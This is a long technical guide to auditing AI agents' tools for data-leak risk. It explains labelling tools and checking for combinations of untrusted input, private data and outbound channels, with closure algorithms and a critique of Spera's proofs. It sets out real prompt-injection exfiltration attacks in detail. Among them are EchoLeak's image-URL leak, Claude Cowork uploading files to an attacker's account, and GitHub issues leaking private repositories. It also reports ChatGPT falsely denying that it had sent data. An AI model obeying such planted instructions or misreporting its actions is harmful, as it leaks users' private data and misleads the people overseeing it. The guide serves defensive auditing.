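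Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no new or changed tool annotations in the July 2026 revision. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published in August, names five priority areas for the project. None is devoted to trust labels, although Model Context Protocol's roadmap includes annotations in the work of a planned group on core features.

The next version of the standard is due on 30 March 2027. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a schedule in November under which every proposal must be final about two and a half months before its release. The deadline for the March release is therefore mid-January, which is very soon for a proposal that was a draft in April. The following release is due in September 2027.

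A company that runs both the host and the servers doesn't need to wait. Each tool definition already has a `_meta` field for custom data, and the company could store U, P, O and S labels there for its own host to read. Other hosts would ignore them.

### Labels from descriptions, code and trial runs

A language model can label tools by reading their names and descriptions and answering the four questions. This is the only practical way to label very large numbers of tools, and one census used it to label 12,230.

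A model that reads only the descriptions can't detect the mismatches between description and code that Shi and colleagues found. A malicious developer could also write in a description that a security team has already classed the tool as harmless, and the model might then label it that way. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, that the notes explaining a tool's inputs can contain such text too.

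Even accurate tool descriptions can leave out information the audit needs. For example, "Returns a ticket by number" doesn't specify whether the tickets come from the public or from staff. The auditor can partly fix this by giving the model the inventory's entries on who can write the content each tool returns and what data the tool can reach.

Analysing a tool's source code avoids relying on its description, and a trial run shows what the code does in practice. The scanner mcp-sec-audit does both. According to *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, its static analysis searches Python code and tool metadata for patterns from a rulebook. For example, a call to `subprocess.run`, which starts another program, counts as evidence that the server can execute commands. The scanner gives each capability it finds a confidence value, and the weighted sum of these values is a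 risk score out of 100.

For its dynamic analysis, mcp-sec-audit starts the server in a container and calls the tools with hostile arguments, such as shell commands and file paths that lead outside the permitted folder. A monitor in the operating system's kernel records which files the server opens, which commands it runs and which machines it contacts. mcp-sec-audit uses these records to calculate a second risk score.

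The researchers tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it can't yet read JavaScript. Dynamic analysis flagged all nine. The paper reports that scores averaged 36.2 points higher under dynamic analysis, but the nine increases it lists average about 52.

Both averages mostly reflect the JavaScript servers, whose scores went from zero to between 60.7 and 65.3. On the two Python servers, which both methods could examine, the scores rose by 19.5 and 19.2 points. These gains are a better guide to what trial runs add to a working code search, although they come from only two servers.

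Five of the JavaScript servers got the same score, 60.7, despite having different flaws, including planted instructions, outdated packages and a name resembling that of a trusted server. The score may depend more on what any JavaScript server does when it runs than on the flaw. The test included no harmless servers, so it can't rule this out or show how often the scanner raises false alarms.

In a separate test, the scanner flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) from MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool descriptions. The paper also reports a 100% detection rate, but only for samples that contain explicit signs of a capability. The lower figure is more informative because an attacker can leave such signs out.

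The auditor still has to translate the capabilities the scanner finds into legs. Writing a file counts as S, and connecting to an outside machine usually counts as O. Reading a file counts as P only if the file is private, and as U only if an outsider could have written it. The auditor can rarely determine either from the code, so they have to go back to the inventory.

Pattern matching also flags harmless code that resembles a dangerous call, and misses dangerous calls that the developer has disguised or made indirectly. Trial runs miss any behavior that the test calls don't trigger. For example, a tool that uploads data only when it receives a real customer number will look harmless if the tester invents the numbers. A trial run can also delete files or send emails, so the auditor should run it on a copy of the system with invented data and dummy accounts.

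These methods miss different things, so the auditor should give a tool a label if any one of them supports it, and remove it only after someone has checked the code, credential or data behind it. This will produce some false alarms, but a person can usually dismiss one in a few minutes, whereas a missing label is likely to go unnoticed. Even a well-checked label applies only to the version in the inventory, since an update can make it false.

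### Labelling the support assistant

The shop's auditor can now label the assistant's four tools. The middle column shows the hints that an honest developer might set.

| Tool | Likely MCP hints | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Read-only, closed world | U |
| `query_customers` | Read-only, closed world | P |
| `search_wiki` | Read-only, closed world | P |
| `post_internal_note` | Not read-only, not destructive, closed world | S |

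The first three tools have identical hints, although one of them lets in strangers' text and the other two return private data.

Customers write the tickets, so `read_ticket` is U. Tickets also contain addresses and complaints, so the tool would also be P if it could open other customers' tickets. The auditor requests a different customer's ticket during a session, and the helpdesk server rejects the request because it returns only the ticket that started the session. That ticket's author already knows what it contains, so the auditor leaves out P and corrects the "data reached" entry.

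`query_customers` is P, since the earlier test showed that it can return any customer's details. It isn't S, because it runs one fixed lookup and can't change a record. Customers type their own names and addresses, but the tool isn't U, because the order system rejects an instruction when the auditor tries to save it as a surname and then as a street name. If the shop adds a free-text box for delivery instructions, the tool will become U.

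The wiki contains the shop's refund rules, including the amount below which staff don't ask for proof. Publishing that amount would invite fraud, so the auditor marks `search_wiki` P. The auditor doesn't mark the tool U, because only staff can edit the wiki and they confirm that they never paste customers' messages into it.

`post_internal_note` is S because it adds text to a ticket. Customers can't open internal notes, and the inventory lists only staff as readers, so the tool list gives the auditor no reason to mark the tool O.

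## Outbound channels that a tool list does not show

`post_internal_note` may be an outbound channel, although the auditor left it without an O (outbound) label because only staff can open internal notes. The staff screen may contact other servers when it displays a note, and a tool list does not show those connections.

An auditor can usually judge U and P from what a tool returns. O is easier to miss because it also depends on what other programs do with the agent's output. A browser displays it, a chat program previews its links, and a logging service stores it. Even the model's final answer can carry data out, although writing an answer isn't a tool call. Automated scans can miss these channels for the same reason. Invariant Labs (2025) released a scan that records whether an attacker could use each tool to get data out, but it examines the MCP servers and toolsets installed on a machine,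 so it would miss a staff screen that displays the agent's output.

It helps to sort the hidden channels by what carries the data:

- The display: a screen loads a remote image or previews a link in text that the agent wrote.
- The network: the agent's machine requests a page, looks up a name or downloads a package.
- Permitted services: the agent may contact an approved service where the attacker also has an account.
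- Shared records: the agent writes to something outsiders can read, such as a public issue, a code commit, a calendar invitation or a log.

### The display

A remote image can carry data out just as a web fetch can, because the browser requests whatever address the model wrote, even if nobody clicks on anything. Link previews can leak data in the same way, because the chat program fetches the linked page to get its title and picture.

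*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that used a remote image to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. An outsider sends an employee an email with instructions that seem meant for the employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions lead the model to pick the most sensitive item in its context and put it in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sends that item out when it requests the image.

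Microsoft had two defences against this last step. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but it missed those whose address was written on a separate line. The web page also restricted the browser to loading images from a list of domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft's server, which passed the stolen data on to the attacker's server.

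In Copilot, the mailbox supplied untrusted input, the mailbox and internal files supplied private data, and the answer screen was the outbound channel. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. An auditor who looked only at its tools could easily have concluded that it had no way to send data out.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts.

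About a year later, researchers got data out of Copilot through an image again. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which an employee clicks a link to Copilot's enterprise search that contains the instructions. Copilot turned any HTML in its answers into harmless text only after it had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image. This time the request went through Bing's image search, which was on the list of allowed domains and fetches addresses that users give it. Microsoft has patched this flaw too.

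ForcedLeak, which Noma Security found in Salesforce's Agentforce in 2025, is the case most like the shop's assistant. In Willison's account, the attacker fills in a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee asks the agent about that enquiry, the answer includes an image whose URL contains the email addresses of other potential customers. Salesforce's page could load images only from listed domains, but one domain's registration had expired, so the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agents from generating links to untrusted domains.

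### The network

Some tools make outside requests even though their names don't suggest it. Notion's agent had a search tool that accepted a full web address as a query. Willison reports a demonstration in which hidden text in a PDF got the agent to "search" for an address containing a list of clients and their revenue, which sent the list to the attacker's site. Package installers also make outside requests, because they contact the registry specified in the command. Public registries accept uploads too, and one of Anthropic's models published a malicious package on PyPI.

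A machine that can't open web pages may still be able to look up domain names. Before a program can contact a server by name, it uses the domain name system (DNS) to find the server's numerical address. DNS passes lookups for an attacker's domain to the attacker's own name server, so a program can send out data by looking up a name in that domain that begins with the data.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an outbound channel in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The environment blocked ordinary internet connections but still answered domain name lookups. The researchers built a customised ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded lab results, it sent the patient's name and the model's medical assessment to the researchers' server without any warning or request for approval. The researchers could also send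 commands into the environment through the same channel. OpenAI, which had already identified the problem itself, finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

In Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, the browser appeared to be restricted to safe sites. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (November 2025) describes a developer who gives the agent an integration guide found online. The guide contains instructions in one-point type that lead the agent to collect code and cloud credentials. By default, the agent's file-reading tool can't open the credentials file, so the agent prints the file with a shell command. It then adds the credentials to a web address and tells a second agent to open that address in a browser.

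The browser could open only sites on an allowlist, but Google's default list included a public request-logging site, where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. The guide supplied U, the developer's files supplied P, and the browser supplied O. An inventory entry that read "browser, allowlisted sites only" would have been accurate, but the auditor would have had to check what each site on the list does to find the channel.

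On the same day, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* described two more ways for data to leave, through a tool for reading web pages and through images in the agent's answers. Its author had reported both in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, the editor on which Google based Antigravity.

Google at first responded mostly by warning new users about data theft and publishing a list of known issues that it said it was working to fix. By April 2026 Antigravity had a restrictive setting called Strict Mode, but *Google fixes critical prompt injection flaw in “Antigravity”* (2026) reports that Google had to patch a flaw that let attackers bypass it. An auditor should still read the allowlist in the installed copy.

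### Permitted services

Data can get out through an allowlist even when every site on it is reputable. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact very few domains. One of them is Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. In its demonstration, the victim connects a folder of confidential property files and uploads a document containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent uses that key to upload the largest file it can find to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork doesn't ask the user to approve any of this. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

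The uploaded document supplied U, the folder supplied P, and the API supplied O. An inventory would have listed the destination as Anthropic, which the user already trusts with the files. To find the channel, the auditor would have had to ask who else can have an Anthropic account.

Anthropic has since fixed the flaw. According to its *How we contain Claude across products*, a proxy inside the virtual machine now lets a request through to the API only if it carries that machine's own session token. The proxy is needed because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic also suggests treating an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", since it permits everything an agent can do through that domain, including uploading files to a stranger's account. Allowing cloud storage and code hosting domains carries the same risk, because an attacker can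 often open an account there for free.

### Shared records

An agent can also leak data by writing to a record that an outsider can already open, like the support ticket in the Supabase demonstration. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user who has connected an agent to their public code repository and several private ones through GitHub's MCP server. Anyone can file an issue on the public repository, and an attacker files one that contains instructions for the agent. When the user asks the agent to look at the open issues, it reads those instructions. It then reads the private repositories and puts what it finds into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public one.

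In the demonstration, the pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop, the host, asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

The public issues supplied U, the private repositories supplied P, and the public pull request supplied O. An auditor would easily have marked the pull-request tool S, because it changes a repository. It is easier to overlook that the tool can also supply O, depending on the repository named in the call. A pull request on a private repository goes to colleagues, but anyone can read one on a public repository.

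Invariant Labs argued that GitHub alone couldn't solve this by patching its server, because the server's code wasn't at fault. GitHub nevertheless made such attacks harder in August 2025, when it began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories and blocking those that contain secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). It acknowledges that this doesn't stop leaks of other private data, so the salary and the moving plans would presumably still have got through. The same release added tools for creating gists, which are shareable snippets of text and another possible outbound channel.

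In December, GitHub changed its server to remove hidden text from issues and pull requests by default. It also added an optional "lockdown mode", which withholds public issues, pull requests and comments written by people who don't have permission to change the repository. These changes make untrusted input (U) much harder to exploit but don't affect the outbound channel (O), since the agent can still publish to a public repository. The same release lets users remove that ability by loading only the tools they need.

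### How to look for hidden channels

The auditor should begin by listing every place where the agent's output ends up, including chat windows, staff screens, notification emails, phone apps, tickets, shared documents and logs. The auditor should then record who can read each one and what it loads automatically.

Some places load content only from approved domains, and an agent's machine may have a similar list. The auditor should ask the same questions about every domain on either list:

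- Does it fetch addresses that users give it, as the Teams and Bing services did?
- Can an outsider open an account there or see the requests it receives?
- Does the organisation that was supposed to own it still own it?

Next, the auditor tests each place with a marker, a made-up string that appears nowhere else, such as the surname of an invented customer. The auditor also needs a web server and a domain of their own, set up to log every page request and name lookup. The test has four steps:

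1. Write some text containing a remote image and a link, with the marker in both addresses. Post it by calling the agent's tool directly.
2. Open the text in every program that displays it. Repeat this for each way of writing an image or link that the program accepts.
3. From the agent's machine, try to load a page from the test server and look up a name that contains the marker.
4. Log in as an outsider, such as a customer, and search for the marker in everything that account can open.

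The first step leaves out the model because a model might refuse to write the image, and the auditor would then learn nothing about the screen. If the agent shows its answers while it is still writing them, the auditor should also have it produce an answer containing the image, because SearchLeak worked only while the answer was being written.

The auditor should look for the results in the test server's logs, not in the agent's answers. When Check Point's researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the uploaded medical data anywhere, it said no, although their server had already received it. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) had an agent summarise web pages whose titles and descriptions contained instructions to send out a secret. The agent sent the secret in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the answer's text missed 95% of those leaks. The agent used a small open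 model with the secret already in its context, so the 89% rate is weak evidence about stronger systems. The 95% miss rate is more relevant here because a request to an outside server needn't leave any trace in the answer.

Lan and colleagues also split secrets across several requests, which reduced the amount leaked per request by 73%. The auditor should therefore investigate any unexpected request, even if it contains only part of the marker.

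Monitoring the company's own network can miss outbound requests because some agents run on their vendor's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent through a user's Gmail inbox. The agent's outbound request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have shown up in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers.

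If no request arrives, the auditor has ruled out only the routes they tried. For example, ChatGPT's code environment would have passed if the auditor had only tried to load web pages.

Markers can also stay in place after the audit. Anthropic staff shared a working attack prompt in Slack, then realised that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

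### The remote image on the staff screen

For the shop's support assistant, the auditor lists three places where output ends up:

| Place | Who can read it | What it loads automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Internal notes on the staff screen | Support staff | Unknown |
| The assistant's log file | The shop's developers | Nothing, because it is plain text |
| The model provider's systems | The provider | Nothing |

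Customers and the public can't read any of them. None of the four tools accepts a web address or runs code, so the model has no obvious way to make the assistant's server contact an outsider. That leaves the unknown entry in the table.

The auditor opens a dummy ticket and calls `post_internal_note` with a note containing a remote image. The image's address points to the auditor's server and ends with the surname of an invented customer. When a member of staff opens the ticket, they see a broken-image icon in the note, and the server logs a request containing the surname.

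The request came from the staff member's computer, so the network policy on the assistant's server had no effect on it. The helpdesk's page has no list of approved image domains, so it will load an image from any address. An image address can hold at least one customer's details, and a note can contain many images.

The auditor replaces "Unknown" in the table with "remote images from any address" and adds "any web server, through images" to the destinations for `post_internal_note`. The tool's label changes from S to both S and O.

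## Checking the inventory for dangerous combinations

Once every tool is labelled, the auditor can check for dangerous combinations. The quickest check adds up the labels in a session. A flow graph also accounts for the order in which the agent can call its tools, and a closure calculation finds abilities that no single tool has.

### Adding up the labels

The first check collects the labels of every tool in a session and looks for U (untrusted input), P (private data) and O (an outbound channel). If the tools are t₁ to tₙ, and L(t) is the set of labels on tool t, the session has the lethal trifecta when

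{U, P, O} ⊆ L(t₁) ∪ L(t₂) ∪ … ∪ L(tₙ)

In words, all three labels appear somewhere in the session, whether on three tools or on one.

The check has to cover the whole session, including the host's built-in tools. According to Model Context Protocol's March post, several of the proposed annotations are meant to let a host detect automatically when a session combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

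Invariant Labs argues that an auditor must consider every possible combination of an agent's tools, since the agent may use any of them together. The number of combinations doubles with each new tool, so four tools have 16 and 30 tools have more than a billion. The auditor can check the full set instead of trying each combination, because removing a tool can't add a label. If the full set lacks a label that a dangerous combination requires, every smaller set lacks it too.

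Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* describes two such rules in Snyk's scanner. The data leak rule checks for an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink, which correspond to U, P and O. The destructive rule checks for an untrusted content tool and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as by deleting a file or sending money.

Before the auditor tested the staff screen, the shop's support assistant had one U tool (`read_ticket`), two P tools (`query_customers` and `search_wiki`) and one S, or state change, tool (`post_internal_note`). The table shows the assistant's result on each check before and after the auditor found the image channel and also marked `post_internal_note` as O.

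| Check | What it flags | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta, or data leak rule | U, P and O | Pass | Fail |
| Rule of Two | U, sensitive access, and either S or O | Fail | Fail |
| Destructive rule | U and an irreversible change | Pass | Pass |

The Rule of Two gave the right result for the assistant partly by luck. The assistant broke the rule because adding a note changes a record. That has nothing to do with images, and a reviewer could easily have dismissed it as a technicality. The shop might also have claimed the rule's exception for human approval, since staff read every suggested answer before replying. But the browser requests a remote image as soon as someone opens the note, so the data has left before anyone can object.

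With the new label, one tool supplies U, two supply P and one supplies O, so the check flags 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 triples:

- `read_ticket`, `query_customers` and `post_internal_note`, which could leak any customer's details;
- `read_ticket`, `search_wiki` and `post_internal_note`, which could leak the amount below which staff refund without proof.

The first is much worse, and the auditor should report it first. For an agent with many tools, a list of triples soon becomes too long to be useful. Ten tools under each of the three labels make 1,000 triples, while a list of the tools under each label has only 30 entries and gives the same information.

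### Flow graphs and the order of calls

The union check ignores the order of tool calls, but data theft depends on it. The attacker's text and the private data must both be in the context before the agent makes the outbound call. Either can arrive first, since an agent may already have looked up a customer when it reads the hostile ticket. If an agent calls one U tool, one P tool and one O tool once each, only the two of six possible orders that end with O are dangerous.

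Toxic flow analysis, which Invariant Labs released in July 2025, a month after Snyk announced that it had acquired the company, takes order into account. A toxic flow is a possible sequence of tool calls that leads from attacker-controlled text to a security violation. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes the method in two steps:

1. The program builds a graph of the sequences in which the agent might use its tools. It records properties of each tool, such as how far to trust it, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out.
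2. The program picks out the sequences that would cause a security violation and gives each one a score.

The graph can draw on configuration files and records of the agent's activity. Those records can confirm that an agent follows a certain sequence, but they are weak evidence that it never will, because an attacker's text may contain a request no user has made. Neither company's announcement gives a formula for the score, so an auditor can't check why one flow ranks above another. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, calls the method a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths in agent systems, but rates it only "Assess", meaning worth exploring but not yet recommended for general use.

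For many agents, considering the order of tool calls doesn't change the result. If the model can choose any tool next, every session with all three legs also allows a dangerous order. The scanner's two documented rules list the tools an attack requires and don't require a particular order.

Order does matter when ordinary code fixes part of the sequence. Suppose the shop has a separate agent that works with a supplier every night. Its program first lets the agent read the sales figures and email a summary to the supplier. It then removes both tools, lets the agent read and sort the supplier's replies, and ends the session. The union check flags the trifecta, but the flow graph clears it because the agent sends its only email before it reads any untrusted text.

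That result holds only while each night starts with an empty context. If the agent saves notes about the replies and loads them the next night, an attacker's text can enter the context before the agent sends the next email, which makes the toxic flow possible again. A prompt that merely tells the model to send the email first wouldn't justify clearing the agent either, since an injection could cause the model to ignore that instruction.

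The support assistant has no such restriction. Each session begins with a ticket, and the model chooses every later call, so it can complete either triple in the required order. It can read the ticket, look up a customer or search the wiki, and then post the note.

A graph can also record whether one tool can use another's results. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes SCAN-MCP, a scanner that examines the tools of one MCP server at a time. The scanner draws an arrow from tool A to tool B if either of two relations holds. In a dataflow relation, B could use something A produces, such as a file or a database record. In an enablement relation, A creates a condition that B requires, as when opening a web page makes its upload button available.

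A language model judges every ordered pair of tools, working from their names and from summaries of what their code does. The program then keeps a chain of tools only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Every arrow represents at least one of the two relations.
- The first tool takes in untrusted input.
- The last tool does something that could harm the server or expose data to the network.
- The arrows form an unbroken path that visits no tool twice.
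- At least one arrow is a dataflow relation.
- The chain has no more than four tools.

A server with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the assistant's four tools would need 12 judgements. The largest server with a reported cost had 22 tools, and judging its 462 pairs cost about 19 cents. In tests on 100 servers, the scanner rejected 79% of 9,871 judgements about pairs. People who reviewed the arrows it kept agreed with about 98% of them.

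Rejecting that many pairs makes the graph far easier to search. But an auditor should be careful about removing arrows, because the model can copy text from any tool's result into any later call. For example, `query_customers` and `post_internal_note` share no file or database, and only the model connects them. SCAN-MCP would also miss a chain of five tools or a trifecta spread across several servers.

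The reviewer needs to judge the risk of a path through the graph before reporting it as a finding. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) argues that this takes more than knowing that one operation depends on another. It also takes evidence about where the data came from, which trust boundaries it crosses, what guards are in the way, and what privileges the code has. For a capability audit, most of this evidence is already in the inventory's fields for writers, approval and credentials.

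### Closure and the abilities that tools create together

Some abilities come only from combining tools. Zha and colleagues describe an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The command tool rejects any command containing a forbidden string, such as `rm`, which deletes files, but it doesn't check the scripts that a command runs. An attacker can therefore use the first tool to write a script containing the forbidden command and the second to run it.

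*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proposes a way to calculate such effects. Spera is affiliated with a company, Minerva CQ, and the paper reports a provisional patent on its methods, so Spera has a commercial interest in them.

The method uses rules, each with a set of preconditions and a result. A rule fires only when all its preconditions are present. For example, one rule might be that an agent that can both write files and run scripts can run any code.

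The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that A makes possible. Formally, it is the smallest set C with two properties:

- C contains everything in A.
- Whenever C contains all the preconditions of a rule, it also contains the rule's result.

A program could find the closure by going through the rules again and again until nothing new appeared. Spera's algorithm saves work by counting how many preconditions each rule still lacks:

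1. Give each rule a counter equal to its number of preconditions.
2. Put every capability in A into a queue.
3. Take a capability out of the queue, and subtract one from the counter of every rule that has it as a precondition.
4. If a counter reaches zero, put that rule's result into the queue, unless it has been there before.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty. The closure is everything that was ever in the queue.

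Suppose there are n capabilities and m rules, each with one result and at most k preconditions. Each capability enters the queue at most once, and the program reduces each rule's counter at most k times. The running time therefore grows at most in proportion to n + mk, written O(n + mk). A thousand rules with three preconditions each would take at most 3,000 subtractions, which is trivial for a computer.

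Suppose the shop also has a reporting agent with three tools. `read_feedback` reads comments from a public web form, so it is labeled U. `save_file` writes a text file to a folder, so it is labeled S. `run_script` runs a script from that folder and returns only whether the script finished. It is also labeled S, because staff wrote all the scripts and they only draw charts from public figures. The session has no P or O label, so the trifecta check passes.

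The inventory contains two other relevant facts. The account that runs the scripts can read a file of customer records, and the machine has an open internet connection. The auditor writes four rules:

1. Saving a file and running a script give the ability to run any code.
2. Running any code, with an account that can read private files, gives P.
3. Running any code, with an open internet connection, gives O.
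4. U, P and O together make data theft possible.

The next table follows the algorithm through these rules. The counters start at 2, 2, 2 and 3.

| Taken from the queue | Counters after the step | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Save a file | Rule 1: 1 | Nothing |
| Run a script | Rule 1: 0 | Run any code |
| Account can read private files | Rule 2: 1 | Nothing |
| Open internet connection | Rule 3: 1 | Nothing |
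| U | Rule 4: 2 | Nothing |
| Run any code | Rule 2: 0; Rule 3: 0 | P and O |
| P | Rule 4: 1 | Nothing |
| O | Rule 4: 0 | Data theft |
| Data theft | No change | Nothing |

The closure contains P and O even though no tool has either label. An attacker could submit a comment telling the agent to save and run a script that uploads the customer records.

The closure's usefulness depends on its rules and starting facts. If the auditor hadn't thought of the first rule, the reporting agent would have passed. Detecting the support assistant's image channel also takes a rule that posting a note gives O when the staff screen loads remote images. Even if the auditor had written that rule in advance, the closure would have missed the channel until the auditor tested the screen and found that it loaded remote images.

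Rules with several preconditions seem to be common in ordinary work. Spera examined 900 recorded task sequences from two public benchmarks and found such a dependency in 42.6% of them. The tasks weren't attacks, so the figure doesn't measure how many combinations are dangerous. It also depends partly on automatic labelling, which Spera checked by hand on only a tenth of the sequences.

The auditor can't enter a human approval step, such as "a manager approves refunds", as a capability that removes a danger, because adding a capability can make a safe set unsafe but can never make an unsafe set safe. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), derives this property from a proof that the rules are equivalent to a simple part of Datalog, an established database query language. The auditor can instead list "issue refunds without approval" as a capability unless a program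 enforces the approval.

### Why two safe sets can have an unsafe union

Spera's main result is that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. Three capabilities are enough to prove it. Call them a, b and f, where f is forbidden, and suppose the only rule is that a and b together give f. Then:

- cl({a}) = {a}, because the rule lacks b. This set is safe.
- cl({b}) = {b}, because the rule lacks a. This set is safe too.
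- cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}, because the rule fires. The union is unsafe.

The reporting agent, for example, might be allowed to save files and run scripts. Together, these let it run any code it writes, so approving each one separately doesn't cover the combination.

This couldn't happen if every rule had only one precondition, because anything reachable from the union would then be reachable from one of the two sets alone. Spera's proof of the effect is correct and very short. Spera describes the result as the first formal proof for AI systems built from separate capabilities, but acknowledges that the effect is well known in logic and that security researchers have studied it for decades.

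*ChainCaps* (2026) addresses the same problem while the agent is running. It attaches permissions to each piece of data, and those permissions can only shrink as the data passes from tool to tool. If a customer's record had no permission to leave the shop, a note containing a copy of it wouldn't have that permission either.

The three-capability example also disproves one of Spera's other claims. The closure gain of a set is the number of capabilities by which the closure grows when an agent acquires that set. The paper claims that this gain is submodular, meaning that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than it would to a smaller one inside it. Starting from nothing, the gains in the example are:

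- 1 for acquiring a;
- 1 for acquiring b;
- 3 for acquiring both, because f comes with them.

b adds one capability to the empty set, but two to a set that already contains a. If the gain were submodular, the pair could add at most 1 + 1 = 2 capabilities. The paper's proof relies on the claim that closure sizes always have diminishing returns, which the example contradicts.

The paper uses this mistaken claim to justify a greedy program, which always picks the capability with the largest immediate gain and is supposed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. Without submodularity, the paper has no basis for that guarantee. A tool that adds little by itself may also be the last precondition of a dangerous rule, so an auditor shouldn't skip it.

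### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is a dangerous set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one member is removed. The reporting agent's five starting capabilities are the feedback form, the file tool, the script tool, the account's access to private files and the internet connection. They form a minimal unsafe set because the rules no longer lead to data theft if any one of them is removed.

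These sets make good audit findings because they contain nothing irrelevant. Every unsafe session contains at least one of them, so a complete list covers every danger that the rules can express. The support assistant has two:

- `read_ticket`, `query_customers`, `post_internal_note` and a staff screen that loads remote images;
- `read_ticket`, `search_wiki`, `post_internal_note` and a staff screen that loads remote images.

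They match the two triples from the union check but also include the staff screen, which had no label of its own because it isn't a tool.

To test whether a set B is minimally unsafe, a program computes cl(B) and confirms that it contains something forbidden. Then, for each member of B, it confirms that the closure of the other members is safe. It doesn't have to check smaller subsets, because every subset of a safe set is safe. The test takes |B| + 1 closure computations, where |B| is the number of members in B, so it takes five for either of the assistant's sets.

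This test is fast, because each closure takes only O(n + mk) time. Spera claims that it is coNP-complete, but that can't be true unless P = NP, because otherwise no coNP-complete problem has a fast general method. Spera's own proof lists the same |B| + 1 checks, then argues that the test is hard by reducing another problem to it. But a program can solve that problem quickly in much the same way. Spera's follow-up paper repeats the mistake. Neither this error nor the one about closure gain affects the closure algorithm or the proof about unions.

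Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be impractical because there may be so many. Suppose an attack has 20 preconditions and the agent has two different tools that could supply each one. Those 40 tools give 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, or just over a million. Spera claims in the follow-up that a program can list the sets in time polynomial in their number, but even if that is true, a million findings are too many for anyone to read.

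Finding one minimal unsafe set is much easier. The program starts with every capability in an unsafe session and tries removing each one in turn. If the remaining set is still unsafe, the program leaves that capability out. Otherwise, it puts it back. For the support assistant, suppose the program tries `read_ticket` first and puts it back, because without it there is no untrusted input. It then leaves out `query_customers`, because the wiki still supplies private data. It keeps everything else, so it ends with the set that leaks the refund limit and never reports the one that leaks customers' details.

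The auditor can avoid this by running the program once for each harm, with only that harm forbidden. If the forbidden result is "customers' details reach an outsider", the program leaves out `search_wiki` and returns the more serious set. If it is "the refund limit reaches an outsider", the program returns the other set.

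## What automated audits of public tool servers have found

Several research groups have automated parts of a capability audit and run them on thousands of public MCP servers. Two studies are especially useful to an auditor. One labelled the tools of 1,360 servers as U (untrusted input), P (private data) or O (outbound channel), then attacked agents that had all three kinds of tool. The other read the source code of 10,121 servers and looked for dangerous chains of tools within each server.

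### How common each leg is

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Server*, carried out the census of 12,230 tools. They first posted it in September 2025 and have revised it since. Their program, MCP-SEC, collected servers from two public directories and a list on GitHub, taking only those that start with a single command. It then worked in three stages:

1. It connected to each server and recorded every tool's name, description and inputs.
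2. A language model read all of a server's tools together and decided which ones could bring in outside text, read private data or send text out. Three people checked its labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.
3. The code editor Cursor called each flagged tool. Where they could, the researchers planted fake secrets and marked web pages, so that the chat log would show whether the tool had really read or sent them. A model judged each log, and three people checked its verdicts.

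The second stage flagged 5,666 tools, or 46% of the total. The third confirmed 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of the total.

| Leg | Confirmed tools | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| U | 487 | 128 |
| P | 406 | 155 |
| O | 190 | 96 |
| Any leg | 1,062 | 370 |
| All three legs | 2 | 2 |

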